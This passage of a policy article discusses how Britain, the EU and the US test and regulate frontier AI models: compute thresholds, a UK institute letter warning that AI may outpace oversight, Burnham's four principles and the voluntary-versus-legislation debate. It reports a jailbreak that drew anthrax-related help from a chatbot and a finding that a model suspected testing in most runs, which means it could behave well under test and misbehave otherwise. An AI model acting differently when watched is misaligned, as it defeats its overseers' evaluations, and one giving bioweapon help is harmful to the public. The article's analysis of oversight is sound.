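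The act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the Commission can add other models. Tech Policy Press notes that computing power is easy to measure before training begins, but that a developer can stay just under a threshold, use a more efficient method, or add dangerous abilities later with relatively little extra training. The threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it can't show which of them would give someone a recipe for anthrax.

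A European company's legal duty also begins with testing its own product. That gives it a reason to test, but not to try as hard as Davies's team does. The Commission can check the company's work, but a right to inspect a model is of little use without people who know how to break one. The Commission lacks such people, while Britain has them but has no right to inspect.

### The letter of November 2026

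In a letter of 29 November to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, the British institute's directors suggested that the methods other governments were learning from the institute might soon be inadequate. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

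They were worried about companies using AI to build their next models. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If AI takes over more of this work, new models could arrive faster while people understand less about how they were made. A 30-day review would be much harder to fit between models released six weeks apart than between models released six months apart.

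The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Their letter is mainly about systems that might act against their developers' wishes without anyone attacking them, whereas in the anthrax test in London, people made a chatbot do something its developer had trained it not to do.

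Testing how a model will behave when left unsupervised is harder than testing whether it can be jailbroken. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs, according to Faisal. A model could pass by behaving well whenever it suspects a test, then misbehave in ordinary use. This matters less for jailbreaks, because a dangerous answer is a real failure whether or not the model suspected a test. But it matters a lot for any government that hopes a few weeks of testing before release will show whether a model is safe to leave unsupervised.

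### Burnham's four principles

Burnham told the committee that Britain would build an international agreement on four principles:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
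- **AI for good:** developers concentrate on beneficial uses and keep their models away from people who would misuse them.

Independent verification is the principle closest to the institute's existing work, but it could go further than that work does. Burnham said that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", as the evaluators in the American SAFE AI draft would be. The Prime Minister's Office left this detail out of its published statement. Embedding would matter a great deal because an expert inside a company could see how it trains a model and would be much harder to shut out for 17 days.

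The last principle bears most directly on anthrax. It is also hard to reconcile with releasing open-weight models.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November, though he accepted that governments might need to act sooner. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. So Britain is now openly trying to make the institute the blueprint that the newspaper described in May. If other governments adopt the standards, that will be much better evidence of British influence than was available in May.

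Companies have already signed up to a less demanding set of ten principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those backing them on 4 December (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), although critics could cite them against a company that ignored them.

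The British government wants international principles before it considers an AI bill, and it has set no timetable for the bill (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for comprehensive legislation in September, and ministers replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had already described a government that wanted to lead on regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

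### Are testing bodies enough?

The James Madison Institute thinks voluntary testing is enough. Companies could give CAISI any model with important new abilities a few weeks before release, which would leave the government time to spot a threat and respond through its existing powers. This would need no new law. The think tank also warns that any regulator able to block a model will eventually become a political tool.

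The warning is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against legislation after June, when the American government blocked two models without any new law on AI testing. The Center for American Progress sees the same danger as a reason to legislate. Its proposal would limit the government as well as the companies. Congress would allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

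British ministers also defend the voluntary approach, saying the institute's findings can inform existing regulators (Westminster Brief). Ritchie disagrees in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, comparing AI with aircraft. He argues that if a plane's engineers thought it had a one in five chance of crashing and still wanted to sell it, we would regulate its design as well as its use. Members of Parliament have also become more doubtful about voluntary promises. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, a committee wrote to the government to ask whether such commitments were still sufficient (UK Parliament).

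The PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* goes further, arguing that even the creators of the most advanced systems may not be able to control them reliably. A ban on superintelligence would address the fear in the institute's letter more directly than the fear raised by the anthrax test, since a chatbot doesn't need to be superintelligent to give someone instructions for making anthrax.

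Much of the disagreement is about what companies do once they know of a problem. If they nearly always fix serious weaknesses before release, a good testing body with no powers may be enough. So far the companies have fixed many weaknesses, but OpenAI didn't wait for the institute's final check on GPT-5.5. Powers over release would matter most in cases like that, where the tester wants more time and the company doesn't want to wait.

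Ritchie's comparison with aircraft also shows that a law would still lack agreed standards. Aviation regulators have detailed standards for how much strain a wing must bear, but nobody has agreed how many hours a chatbot's safeguards should hold out against an expert, or how often a model may fail in thousands of attempts. Parliament could more easily require companies to give testers access, report incidents and allow a retest after a repair, because none of these requires an agreed pass mark. A power to block a release would eventually need one.
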